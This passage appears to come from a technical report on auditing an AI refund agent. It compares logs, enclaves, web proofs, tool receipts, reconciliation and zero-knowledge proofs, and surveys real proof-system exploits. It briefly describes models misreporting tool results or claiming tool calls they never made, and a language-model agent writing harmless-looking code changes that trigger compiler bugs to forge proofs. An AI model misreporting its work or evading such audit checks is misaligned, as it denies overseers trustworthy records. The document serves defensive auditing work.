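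Re-running a sample of answers works best against frequent cheating. If a provider uses a cheaper model for one answer in ten, and the auditor picks 30 answers at random, the chance of picking at least one from the cheaper model is 1 - 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. If the provider has faked only one answer among 10,000, the chance of picking it is 0.3 percent. The provider must also commit to its answers before the auditor picks, for instance by registering the log. Otherwise, it could use the named model to produce new versions of the chosen answers.

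An auditor can test a disputed answer directly, but a refund call may contain only 30 tokens, a tenth as many as the test for 4-bit weights used. If the shop had changed the amount in the call by hand, one token might diverge sharply while the average stayed low. Karvonen and colleagues describe scoring rules that give more weight to rare, large divergences, and these would work better here.

### What the checker has to be given

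A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights and the conversation from the auditor. Re-running the model requires both. For each answer, the checker needs:

- the weights and their numerical precision
- the complete input, including the shop's instructions and all tool results
- the answer as the exact sequence of tokens
- the seed, the temperature and any other sampling settings
- software that the checker trusts, and a set of honest runs for the threshold

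The log program has to save most of this when the agent acts, because nobody can reconstruct a seed or an old set of instructions a year later. The checker will also read the customers' messages, so it needs a legal basis to read them and has to keep them safe.

For an open-weight model, the checker can obtain the weights without the provider's help. If the shop sets the temperature to zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the checker doesn't need a seed either. Karvonen and colleagues used this approach in a small study of companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

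A business that uses a closed model can't give its auditor the weights to rerun the model. The model company could do the rerun, but the auditor would then have to trust the company under examination. Otherwise, the company would have to let an outside checker onto its premises. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a small proof that compares the original answer with the rerun and keeps both texts private. The comparison needs about 19,000 constraints for a 1,000-character answer, compared with roughly 10 billion for a whole transformer. But the proof covers only the comparison, so a dishonest company could submit the original answer again as the rerun. The paper acknowledges that the rerun would still need an enclave or a full proof of the model's computation.

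## Missing actions and false inputs

An attestation report or zero-knowledge proof covers only the data its program received. Neither would reveal the missing 950-euro refund, or that e2 lists a 120-euro coat at 180 euros.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof that an auditor can't establish from the records alone that no action is missing. Suppose the shop pays out only the 180 euros in one version of an afternoon, and in another it also pays out 950 euros without leaving a trace in its log. The auditor receives identical records in both cases, so any check that uses only these records must give the same answer. If that answer is "complete", it is wrong for the second version. The paper applies this argument to signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints, but it also holds for enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs if the extra payment doesn't pass through them. The paper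 also cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues, in which a hash chain over the log of an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Four different faults could mislead the auditor of the refund log:

- An action takes a route that the log program doesn't see. For example, an employee pays the 950 euros through the payment provider's website.
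- An entry disappears before the program commits to it. The 950-euro refund passes through the program, which crashes or skips the entry.
- A tool returns false data, such as the wrong price for the coat.
- A reader misunderstands a true entry. An employee clicked "OK" in a chat window, and the auditor takes this for a manager's approval.

### Giving the log program the only payment key

If the log program holds the only access key to the payment provider, the agent has to send every refund through the program. The program records the order and applies the 200-euro limit before contacting the provider. It would therefore record the attempt and block the unapproved 950-euro refund.

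The auditor can rely on this only if nobody else has a copy of the key. An employee who creates the key on the provider's website and pastes it into the enclave could keep a copy. It would be safer if the program generated a key pair inside the enclave and the provider accepted only orders signed with the private key, though not every provider offers this. The provider would also have to confirm that nobody could make refunds with another key or through its website. The confirmation has to cover the whole audit period, because the shop could add a second key on Monday and delete it on Tuesday.

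Even then, the arrangement covers only one account at one provider. The shop could still send 950 euros by bank transfer or issue a voucher. It may also want an emergency key for days when the log program is down, and that key would again let payments bypass the log. The arrangement also doesn't prevent false prices, because the program will pay 180 euros for a 120-euro coat if it is given the wrong price.

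### Recording an action before it happens

If a program logs a payment only after making it, a crash between the two steps loses the entry, and a dishonest operator could cause such a crash on purpose. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, proposes writing the record first. Every record has a field that shows whether it was made before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, any action that moves money needs one record of the authorisation beforehand and another of the result.

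In the refund log, the program would first record that it was about to refund 180 euros, then order the payment, and then record the provider's answer. If it crashed between the two records, the log would show an intention without a result, and the auditor would know to ask the provider about that refund. IETF's *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), another draft, uses a similar pair of records, a signed permit and a closure record.

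The timing field is only the recorder's claim. Sharif calls a false value a violation of the standard, but a reader can't detect one from the record alone. The program should get an outside timestamp or a transparency log's receipt before it releases the payment, so that the auditor can check the order by comparing that time with the provider's. Sharif estimates that an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a refund.

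The first record must also specify exactly what will happen. In Sharif's sample log, a payment agent transfers 500 pounds. The approval record gives the amount and the policy version but has no field for the payee. The hash of the payment's details first appears in the record labelled as written after the transfer. An operator could therefore approve one transfer and make a different one for the same amount. To prevent this, the program should put a hash of the complete payment order in the first record.

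In more trusted deployments, Sharif recommends that a component independent of the agent, such as a gateway, write the records, and argues that this component has no incentive to omit or alter them. This protects against a faulty or manipulated agent. But if the shop runs both the agent and the gateway, it has an incentive to hide the 950 euros.

### Numbered entries and outside custody

A log program can number its entries and register the latest number and chain value with a transparency log every minute, even if nothing has happened. Outside registration reveals whether someone has removed the log's last entries, and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) uses it for this purpose. The regular schedule also makes gaps visible. If no receipts exist between 14:05 and 14:20, the auditor can ask the provider about payments in those 15 minutes, although the gap is only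 a hint because maintenance would leave the same one.

The numbers have to run across the whole log. In Sharif's format, each session should end with a closing record that states how many records the session contains. But every session starts a new chain with no link to the previous one, so the shop could leave out an entire session without breaking any other chain.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the log to an independent custodian. SCITT is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements with an outside service. The operator's software captures each significant action, including every payment, and signs a record of it. The custodian, which must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, checks that the record has the right number and follows from the previous one. It also rejects records that the operator claims to have captured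 more than 300 seconds before submission. If the record passes these checks, the custodian stores it permanently and issues a receipt.

The custodian would stop the shop from changing e4 next week or showing its auditor and the tax office different logs. But it never sees the refunds, because the shop still captures and signs the records. Emirdag says that a gap in the numbers would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the capturing software, but a gap appears only if the attacker removes a record after it has a number. Software that skips the 950-euro refund and gives the next action the number the refund would have had leaves no gap. Emirdag also allows the custodian to assign the numbers on arrival, in which case a record that never arrives wouldn't leave a gap either.

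The shop could also run a second agent under another identifier and never register it, since the operator assigns the identifiers and each agent has its own chain. Because these records describe completed actions, a crash right after a payment could lose the entry. Combining the custodian with Sharif's method of recording each action beforehand would close that gap. Emirdag acknowledges that a colluding operator and custodian could fabricate or suppress any record.

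### Comparing the log with the provider's statement

The payment provider keeps its own record of what it paid out, because it has to settle its accounts with the shop and the banks. The auditor can check that every refund in this record has an entry in the log, which tests completeness, and that every refund in the log appears in the record, which tests whether the log contains invented payments. The 950 euros would fail the first check whether an employee paid them through the website or the log program skipped the entry.

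The auditor should get the statement directly from the provider, because the shop could edit a copy. The log should store the provider's reference number for each refund, so that two refunds of 180 euros on the same day don't get mixed up. Refunds ordered late in the evening may appear on the next day's statement, so the auditor has to allow for this delay before treating a difference as suspicious.

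A mismatch doesn't show who was responsible. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an invented example in which a company's mail gateway lists four outgoing emails with attachments and the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record shows only the account, so it can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, the provider's statement might not show whether the agent or an employee ordered the 950 euros. The shop should give them separate keys, and the provider should record which key was used to order each refund.

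| Remedy | Payment by another route | Entry dropped before commitment | False price | Misread approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log program has the only payment key | Prevents it at that provider | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recording before execution | Misses it | Leaves an open entry after a crash, but can't stop a program that skips entries | Misses it | Can show that an approval came too late |
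| Numbers and regular receipts | May show a suspicious gap in time | Catches it only if the entry already had a number | Misses it | Misses it |
| Independent custodian | Misses it | Catches it only if the entry already had a number | Misses it | Misses it |
| Provider's statement | Catches it at that provider | Catches it | Catches it if the statement includes the customer's original payment | Misses it |

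Reconciliation is the most useful of these remedies for the refund agent, and it needs no new cryptography. But it works only for actions that leave a record with somebody else. If the agent reads a customer's file without permission or promises a discount it never grants, the bank has no record of it to compare.

### How a web proof works

The provider's record of the original purchase could expose the false price of the coat. If no one else has recorded the data, the auditor would at least want to know that the log program received it from the server named in the log. An ordinary recording of an encrypted web connection is poor evidence of this. The server signs its part of the opening exchange, but after that both sides protect the data with shared secret keys. The client could therefore write a false reply and encrypt it exactly as the server would have.

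zkTLS, also called a web proof, prevents this by giving part of the keys to someone else. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe a version that uses a third party, the notary:

1. The log program and the notary open the connection together. Each has only part of the secret keys, so neither can complete it alone. The server doesn't need to change anything.
2. They jointly encrypt the request and process the reply. Only the log program can read the text.
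3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The log program shows the auditor the relevant parts, such as the price, and hides others, such as its access key.
5. The auditor checks the notary's signature and the server's identity, and confirms that the visible parts match the commitment.

In some versions, the program can also prove a statement about the hidden parts, for example that the price was under 200 euros.

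The auditor has to trust the notary not to conspire with the shop, since together they would have all the keys and could invent a reply. The shop therefore must not run the notary. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among several organisations or running the notary in an enclave. The auditor also relies on the server to keep its key secret, and on the companies that issue web certificates.

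A web proof can't show that the reply is true. In e2, the price came from the shop's own database, so the proof would show only that the shop's server sent "180". The shop could have entered that price. The same limit applies to the web proofs that zkAgent attaches to tool results.

The method is more useful when the server belongs to somebody independent. For example, the shop could fetch its refund statement from the payment provider and pass it to the auditor with a web proof, even if the provider doesn't know about the method. The auditor would have to see the account, the period and every line. Otherwise, the shop could hide the 950-euro line or request only the morning's refunds.

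### VET and its trading agent

Many agents run on a small program that sends requests to models and tools over the web. Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) to show that such an agent's outputs are genuine even if the company hosting the program is dishonest. Each agent gets an identity document that lists its model and tools, their web addresses, and hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies. The document also specifies how to check the evidence for each component, such as which notary's public key to use. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so a host that swaps the model or the notary changes the agent's identity.

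VET uses web proofs for models reached through an API. These proofs show that a reply came from the model company's server, without requiring the company to produce any proof, but they don't show which weights the company used. Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves correctly, so the method can expose a dishonest host but not a dishonest model company.

VeriTrade is a trading agent built to demonstrate VET. It gets prices from CoinGecko and prediction market odds from Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. The market data is public, so it passes through an enclave that forwards requests and attests the replies. The requests to the model contain a secret access key and perhaps private instructions, so they use web proofs, which keep the text hidden from the notary. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with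 web proofs for the model requests and 4.2 seconds when those requests also went through the enclave.

Grigor and colleagues also measured the delay over longer conversations, in which every message resends the earlier ones.

| Model | Direct call | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
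| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

The paper's claim that web proofs typically take less than three times as long as direct calls holds for the first message, but by the 32nd, they took between 3.4 and 7.9 times as long with four of the five models. The test messages were also short, with 500-byte requests and 1-kilobyte replies. The researchers' own notaries accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per connection, which an agent with long instructions and many tool results could exceed. Forwarding requests through an enclave added at most 18 percent to the time.

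VET authenticates the outputs the host chooses to show. The host can withhold others, and the researchers acknowledge that it could present old proofs as new. A dishonest trading company could ask the model for five decisions and publish only the one it liked, with a genuine proof. For the shop, VET could help show that individual entries are faithful, but it wouldn't reveal the missing 950 euros.

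### Receipts from the agent's own software

A model may misreport correct data from a tool or claim to have used a tool it never called. In e5, the agent might tell the customer that a refund is on its way when no payment has been made. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a quick way to catch such errors. The runtime, the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls, creates a receipt for each call with the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the number of results, a few important facts and the time. The runtime protects the receipt with an HMAC, a hash that can only be computed with a secret key, and never gives the model that key.

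The model then labels each claim in its answer as, for example, a tool's output, an inference or a statement without evidence. Basu takes these categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy concerned with sources of knowledge. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt shows three, the program warns the user.

A weakness in the receipt's design is that the published HMAC formula omits the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. The checking program would have to recompute both from the stored output, which the receipt covers with a hash.

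Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial examples in four languages, 1,200 of them with planted errors. It reportedly caught 91 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 4 percent of the correct answers, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. The detection rates for the six types of error range from 78 to 94 percent. Each type appears equally often, so the overall rate should be 87 percent, not 91, and Basu doesn't explain the difference. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

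Basu argues that zero-knowledge proofs are excessive for personal agents because they take minutes per request and need expensive hardware. The speed argument is weaker now that the fastest reported systems need less than a minute for a long answer, though that is still too slow for a chat. Basu's more important argument, that a valid proof doesn't show that the answer is true, is sound. Someone who runs an assistant on their own laptop has little reason to suspect the runtime, and receipts suit them better.

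### When the operator could forge the receipts

The shop's auditor has reason to suspect the runtime, because the shop controls it. The shop knows the secret key, so it could forge a receipt for a tool call that never happened. It could also delete the receipt for the 950 euros. The auditor needs the same key to check an HMAC, and anyone with that key can forge receipts. Ordinary digital signatures would let the auditor check receipts without being able to make them, but the shop could still sign false ones. Putting the runtime and its key in an enclave would help, subject to the same conditions as an attested log program. Basu also excludes tools that return false data, so a receipt for the wrong coat price would pass.

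*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) addresses this problem by having the receiving service sign the receipt. In its protocol, Sello, the payment provider would sign a record of each refund order with its own key, encrypt the record for the agent's owner and publish it in a transparency log. The provider would get the owner's public encryption key from the agent's access token. The shop could not forge the provider's signature or remove a published receipt. In tests on a laptop with a simulated log, making a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28.

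Figuera had in mind an owner who distrusts the company running the agent. With the refund agent, the shop is both the owner and the company running it, so the party under suspicion would hold the key that decrypts the receipts. The auditor could still count the receipts, because each one shows a hash of the access token in plain text. If there were three and the shop had decrypted only two, it would have to explain the third. But the shop could use a second token for the 950 euros without disclosing it. To detect this, the auditor would have to get a list of all the shop's tokens from the provider.

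The transparency log might also return only some of the matching receipts, and a provider that colludes with the shop could sign false ones. Figuera acknowledges both problems and notes that no services had adopted Sello. For payments, an ordinary statement already provides most of the same evidence. Signed receipts would be more useful for services that don't send statements, such as a messaging platform or a customer database.

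### Deciding in advance what would count as an approval

Suppose the log did contain the 950-euro refund, along with an entry showing that an employee had clicked "OK" in the agent's chat window. The entry is true, but the employee might have clicked only to close the window. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* discusses a similar case, in which company policy requires an approval that names an email's recipient and attachment. An employee confirms the email in a chat, but the company's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy despite the confirmation.

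A log format can make such mistakes more likely. In Sharif's format, the outcome "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed if the record was written before the action, but means that the action worked if the record was written afterwards. An auditor who counted every "success" as a completed refund could count one refund twice or include one that failed.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends agreeing on the exact claim before anyone opens the records. The operator and the auditor should specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the shop, the claim might be that every refund over 200 euros in March had an earlier approval from a named manager for that order and amount. The refunds would come from the provider's statement and the approvals from a separate system.

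One large refund without an approval in a complete approval log would contradict the claim. To support the claim, the auditor has to know that the statement covers every refund and match each large one to an approval. Even a matching approval wouldn't show that the manager had read the customer's complaint before signing. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should give a verdict of "undecidable" and name the record. The paper works through this method on invented records but doesn't test it on a real agent.

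## Whom the reader must trust instead of the operator

An auditor who accepts an attested refund log relies less on the shop and more on a chip vendor, a cloud company and several programmers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor relies on a mathematical assumption and a different group of programmers. Most of these people have no stake in whether the shop refunded 950 euros without approval. But any of them could let a false record through by mistake, and a government could order some of them to help forge one.

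### The parties behind an attested record

According to Asad and colleagues, a user of SEV-SNP has to believe that nobody built a backdoor into AMD's silicon, that AMD keeps its root keys secret, that its security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaw, and that its server hands out genuine certificates. In their view, the user replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. The auditor of a refund log also depends on people outside AMD.

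| Party | If dishonest or under government orders | If mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer and maker | Could build in a way to read or change an enclave's memory | Could ship a flaw that exposes keys |
| Holder of the root signing key | Could certify an attestation key for a machine that has no enclave | Could lose the key to a thief |
| Cloud provider | Could tamper with the chip or its memory, or let the shop do it | Could fail to keep intruders out |
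| Attestation-checking service | Could approve a forged report | Could go on approving firmware with known flaws |
| Authors and builders of the log program | Could make it skip certain refunds | Could leave in a bug that customers can exploit |

The auditor can avoid trusting the checking service by verifying reports on their own computer, but it is much harder to avoid trusting the chip vendor. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestation reports for a fake enclave. This wouldn't necessarily let them read a genuine enclave that is already running, but they could still forge audit records, because the fake enclave could sign any log.

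A spy agency would have no reason to do this over a coat refund, but the worry is more realistic for someone challenging a decision by a government's own AI agent, if that government can give orders to the chip vendor. The auditor could require signatures from both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, so that one corrupt vendor would not be enough. But both companies are American, so the US government could give orders to both.

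Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a cloud provider that runs the hypervisor, yet relies on the same provider to guard the building. This is partly reasonable, because many employees may have remote access to a server but far fewer can open its case.

### From source code to measurement

The people who write and build the log program matter most in practice, because the shop may choose them. Reviewers read source code, but a measurement is a hash of compiled code. A reproducible build connects the two, because anyone who follows the same instructions with the same source gets exactly the same bytes.

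To make the build reproducible, the developers fix the compiler version and identify every library by its hash. They also keep dates and folder names out of the finished file and put its parts in a fixed order. The auditor, or several outside builders, can then compile the reviewed source and check that the result's measurement matches the one in the attestation report.

Without a reproducible build, two honest people can compile the same source and get different measurements. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the code was changed, and the auditor has to accept the measurement the builder supplies. After the review, the builder could add a line that skips refunds above 900 euros, and the attestation report would still be genuine.

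If all the outside builders of a reproducible build download the same bad library, their measurements will match even though the build is compromised. The security company Trail of Bits tested whether 25 package managers, the programs that download software libraries, detect malicious code that a compromised repository has added to a legitimate package. Only two verified every package they downloaded.

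They also share a compiler. Compilers sometimes produce wrong code from correct source, and a zkVM would still produce a valid proof of that code's output. *Proving the Wrong Program* reports that between July 2024 and September 2026, the developers of LLVM, which the Rust language uses, fixed at least 124 such compiler bugs that could plausibly affect Rust programs. The study tested 88 known bugs in LLVM and Rust's own compiler on two zkVMs. Of these, 48 made a test program give a wrong output on SP1, and 46 did on Jolt.

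Such accidents seem rare. The researchers compiled 13 existing programs with both faulty and repaired compilers and found no difference in output on any input they tried. But a language-model agent, given a list of known compiler bugs, wrote harmless-looking changes that triggered a bug in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. Most of these changes only made the program fail on a valid input. Four produced a wrong output, including one in a photo editor that would have allowed a proof that an unchanged image had been darkened. Reviewers can't catch such a change by reading the source code, because the source code is correct.

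Reproducible builds can prolong this problem, since a project that pins its compiler version keeps the old bugs after the compiler's developers have fixed them. Whoever approves the log program, whether it runs in an enclave or a zkVM, should therefore check its compiler version against the list of known bugs.

### What a proof rests on

With a zero-knowledge proof, the reader no longer has to trust the chip vendor or the machine's host, but must still trust more than the mathematics. *SoK*, a 2024 survey by Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (not the survey of confidential virtual machines with the same short title), cites 141 published flaws in systems that use short proofs.

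The mathematical assumption is probably the most reliable part. Many proof systems use elliptic curves and assume that nobody can find the secret number s from the points G and s × G. Others assume only that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Researchers have tried to break both assumptions for decades without success, although a large enough quantum computer would break the elliptic curve assumption.

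Some proof systems also need a setup, which turns a secret random number into the public keys for making and checking proofs. Anyone who keeps that number, called the trapdoor, can forge a proof of any statement. Groth16, which has the shortest proofs, needs a new setup for every circuit, while Plonk can reuse one setup for different circuits. If the shop ran the setup alone, it could keep the trapdoor and forge a proof that a log containing the 950 euros obeyed the 200-euro limit.

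The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people each mix in a secret and then delete it. Nobody can reconstruct the trapdoor unless all the participants kept their secrets, so one honest participant is enough. An auditor who takes part and deletes their own secret doesn't have to trust any of the others.

A setup can also fail through carelessness. In March 2026, attackers used forged Groth16 proofs to take $2.26 million from FoomCash, a private lottery that runs on two blockchains. According to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026), the lottery's verifier had been able to accept false proofs since deployment because it used the same value for two constants that must differ. *The Foom Cash Exploit*, a blog post by the pseudonymous ohmygod, traces the error to a skipped step in the setup. Friendly hackers recovered $1.84 million by exploiting the same flaw before the attackers could.

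Proof systems without a trapdoor produce larger proofs that take longer to check. To shorten them, some products wrap these proofs in a Groth16 proof. Chaliasos and colleagues warn that the result is only as trustworthy as its weakest component, so these products still need a setup.

An auditor checking a proof about a language model must also trust whoever published the commitment to the model's weights. The publisher could label the commitment with the wrong model's name, deliberately or by mistake. Developers often describe a model in a model card, but *AI Identity* notes that the card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. The publisher should at least register the commitment in a transparency log, which would expose any attempt to give the auditor one value and customers another.

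### Missing constraints

A small omission in a circuit can make its proofs worthless. The refund circuit needs one equation for each bit of d, the limit minus the refund, to force that bit to be 0 or 1. If the programmer forgets the equation for `b_0`, the shop can set `b_0` to p - 75,000 and satisfy all the remaining equations for a refund of 950 euros. An honest prover still uses only 0 or 1, so ordinary tests would not reveal the mistake.

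Chaliasos and colleagues found that 99 of the 141 flaws were in circuits, and 95 of those 99 were missing constraints. The most common cause was translating ordinary program logic into equations incorrectly, which happened in 34 cases. Missing input checks caused another 25. Of all 141 flaws, 124 could make a verifier accept a false statement, 14 affected honest provers or verifiers, and three leaked private data. Most of the reports came from security audits, so the figures describe the kinds of mistakes auditors find and can't be used to estimate what share of all circuits are flawed.

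A company that uses a zkVM doesn't write its own circuits, so it depends on the zkVM's developers to write them correctly. The testing tool in *Arguzz* (2025) found eleven bugs in three zkVMs, and three of the bugs could let false proofs through. One of these, in RISC Zero, the zkVM that An and colleagues used for network logs, earned a $50,000 reward. Wen and colleagues built a newer tool that found 14 previously unknown bugs in six zkVMs, and the developers have since fixed them all. When tested on 37 known bugs, the newer tool missed 12 and *Arguzz*'s tool missed 32.

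The code that checks proofs can also have bugs. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted four values from the prover without comparing them with trusted ones. A forger could have created unlimited amounts of Dusk's cryptocurrency, which had a market value of about $60 million.

Developers caught several serious flaws in time. The payment system Aztec paid $450,000 for a report of a critical circuit bug, blocked access to the affected function the same day, and fixed the circuit three weeks later. ZKsync's *Incident Report* describes a failure to properly link the results of several circuits. The company says nobody exploited the flaw and credits its other defences.

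In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on this kind of system. By autumn 2026 there had been at least two, one on FoomCash and one on the payment service Payy, which lost about $1.9 million in September 2026 through a forged withdrawal. *Proving the Wrong Program* says that Payy's own circuit was correct and the bug was in the proof software underneath.

In these cases, missing money revealed the attacks. Forging a proof about a refund log removes no money, so the auditor would get no such warning. Wen and colleagues call forgeries "invisible by construction" because the verifier has only a proof that it has accepted as valid.

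### A correct proof of a faulty program

In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers used SP1 to prove that they had found an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic curves, without revealing the circuit. The proof covered a run of a program that simulated the circuit, checked its answers on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources the circuit used.

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a better circuit that did not exist. The supposed circuit used 8.3 million operations, compared with Google's 17 million, and no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations; Google's circuits needed at least 2.1 million of them. Google's verification software accepted the forged proof, which was cryptographically indistinguishable from a genuine one.

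SP1 had worked correctly, but Google's program had not checked its input properly, so a malformed circuit could evade the counting. Google repaired the program, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. The equivalent for the refund log would be an entry written so that the limit-checking program misreads it. The shop controls every entry, so the program has to treat all of them as hostile.

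### One Fiat-Shamir mistake in six systems

A Fiat-Shamir hash has to cover everything the prover could otherwise adjust after seeing the challenge. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems (Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64) left something out of the hash. Some omitted the program's public input or output, and others omitted an intermediate value supplied by the prover.

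In all six, a prover could get a false statement accepted, even a mathematically impossible one. OtterSec set up a public contest in which entrants had to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

OtterSec reported the mistakes between September and December 2025. The developers of four systems fixed them within a week. Expander's developers took until January 2026, and Ceno's took until March. Each fix needed only one or two lines of code.

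The same mistake had caused an earlier group of flaws, nicknamed "Frozen Heart", which Chaliasos and colleagues trace to incomplete descriptions of the hashing in the original papers. They call omissions of this kind a common problem but don't count them separately. OtterSec blames the way academic papers present proof systems, usually as a live exchange between prover and verifier, which leaves the programmer to work out what the hash must cover. In software with several layers, the programmers of each layer may assume that another layer hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to leave out values that seem harmless to omit. Tests with honest provers pass even when a value is missing from the hash.

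An auditor may not hear about such a flaw promptly. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that SP1's maker repaired several flaws before disclosing them and drew criticism over its transparency. Each stored proof should therefore include the exact version of the software that made it. If someone later finds a flaw in that version, the shop can make the proof again with repaired software. Attestation lacks this advantage because nobody can go back and observe last year's program. But the shop needs the original entries to remake the proof, so if it has deleted its customers' data, it cannot replace a proof that is no longer convincing.

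### Records kept for decades

According to Trail of Bits, Google concluded that the first quantum computers able to attack elliptic-curve keys could break one in as little as nine minutes. Google's paper lowered the estimated resources needed by a factor of 20, according to Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat*. Succinct also says the timeline has shortened by decades, but it sells SP1, so that claim deserves some caution. No machine of the required size exists yet.

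Hash chains, Merkle trees and proof systems that use only hashes, such as STARKs, should withstand a large quantum computer if the hashes are long enough. Elliptic-curve signatures, including those on AMD's attestation reports, would fail. Groth16, Bulletproofs and the usual form of Plonk would also fail, allowing a forger to prove false statements.

A quantum computer could find the relationship between the two public points used in Pedersen commitments, which would let the shop open an old commitment to 950 euros as if it contained 180. The computer still could not recover a deleted amount, because the commitment fits every possible amount equally well.

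Quantum computers don't matter for an audit next month, but a court might read a medical or pension record in 2050, when anyone with a capable quantum computer could sign a false record and date it 2026. A receipt from a transparency log would help less than it seems, because the receipt is usually an elliptic-curve signature too. While the old signatures are still reliable, the record's keeper should hash the record together with its attestation reports, certificates, proofs and receipts, and register that hash with a service that uses quantum-resistant signatures. NIST, the US standards institute, published the first standards for such signatures in 2024. Anyone who uses a zkVM should also archive the larger hash-based proof, if there is one, along with its Groth16 wrapper.

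### Four methods compared

The table assumes that the auditor uses each method correctly, for instance by getting chain values from the register and not from the shop.

| Method | Main assumption | Who can break it | Would anyone notice? | What is then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The shop is honest and keeps its key safe | The shop, or a thief with the key | Only if a reader kept an earlier value | All four properties |
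| Outside register | The register shows everyone the same entries | The register, together with the shop | Yes, if witnesses compare roots | Integrity, reliable times and the check for missing final entries |
| Enclave | The attestation key is secret and the measured program is honest | The vendor, whoever has physical access, or the program's authors | Usually not | All four, except that entries already registered keep their integrity and latest possible date |
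| Proof | The mathematics, setup, constraints and software are sound | A prover who knows of a flaw or holds the trapdoor | Usually not | Fidelity, if the proof was about a model's output. A false proof about a registered log leaves the log itself intact |

If whoever runs the register cheats, they leave contradictory signed roots that other people can compare, whereas a forged attestation report or proof leaves no such trace. It therefore makes sense to set up the register first, even though it establishes less than an enclave does.

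### Enclaves, proofs and the argument between them

People who prefer enclaves argue mainly that they are faster. A confidential GPU slows a large language model by only a few percent, while generating a zero-knowledge proof of the model's output takes many times longer than producing the output. Allen and colleagues call enclaves the only practical solution at present for large computations on private data.

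Those who prefer proofs reply that researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware, and that an auditor can't inspect a chip. Anyone can check a proof on any computer, and a software update can repair a faulty proof system but not a processor's memory encryption. Allen and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs "rely on cryptographic hardness alone", which is true of an ideal proof system. But FoomCash and Payy lost money through faulty setup and software, even though the cryptographic assumptions held.

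The argument that zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation is convincing for a whole language model but weak for the refund limit, which takes milliseconds to prove. The objection to hardware is convincing if the shop owns the server and weaker if an independent cloud company guards it. A proof can only process data that somebody has already recorded, so to show which program observed a payment and wrote e4, the auditor needs an enclave or a witness outside the shop.

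Others want to combine enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. Allen and colleagues suggest the best solution may be a new combination of existing approaches. Chaliasos and colleagues describe a "multi-prover" design, in which a system accepts a proof only if a second proof system or an enclave gives the same result. Some projects that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain have experimented with this design.

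### Whether requiring both removes a point of failure

Requiring both methods helps when each independently supports the same claim. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a named open-weight model wrote the refund order for the coat. An enclave can attest that it ran the model, and a proof can show that the weights produce this output. To fake the result, the shop would need both a stolen attestation key and a flaw in the proof software.

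It helps much less with the refund log as a whole, because the enclave shows only where the entries came from and the proof shows only that they obey the limit. A shop with a stolen attestation key could write a false log that leaves out the 950 euros, then produce a valid proof that this log obeys the limit. The proof would still protect the customers' privacy, but it wouldn't protect the auditor from the false log.

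A shared rule also limits the benefit. If the rule ignores goodwill credits, both the enclave and the proof will pass 950 euros recorded as one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the enclave, the proof system and the rule each have an independent 5 percent chance of an undetected fault. With one method, the chance that something is wrong is

`1 - 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%`

With both methods and the same rule, it is

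`1 - 0.95 × (1 - 0.05 × 0.05) = 5.24%`

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the rule, so a third or fourth method would hardly reduce it further.

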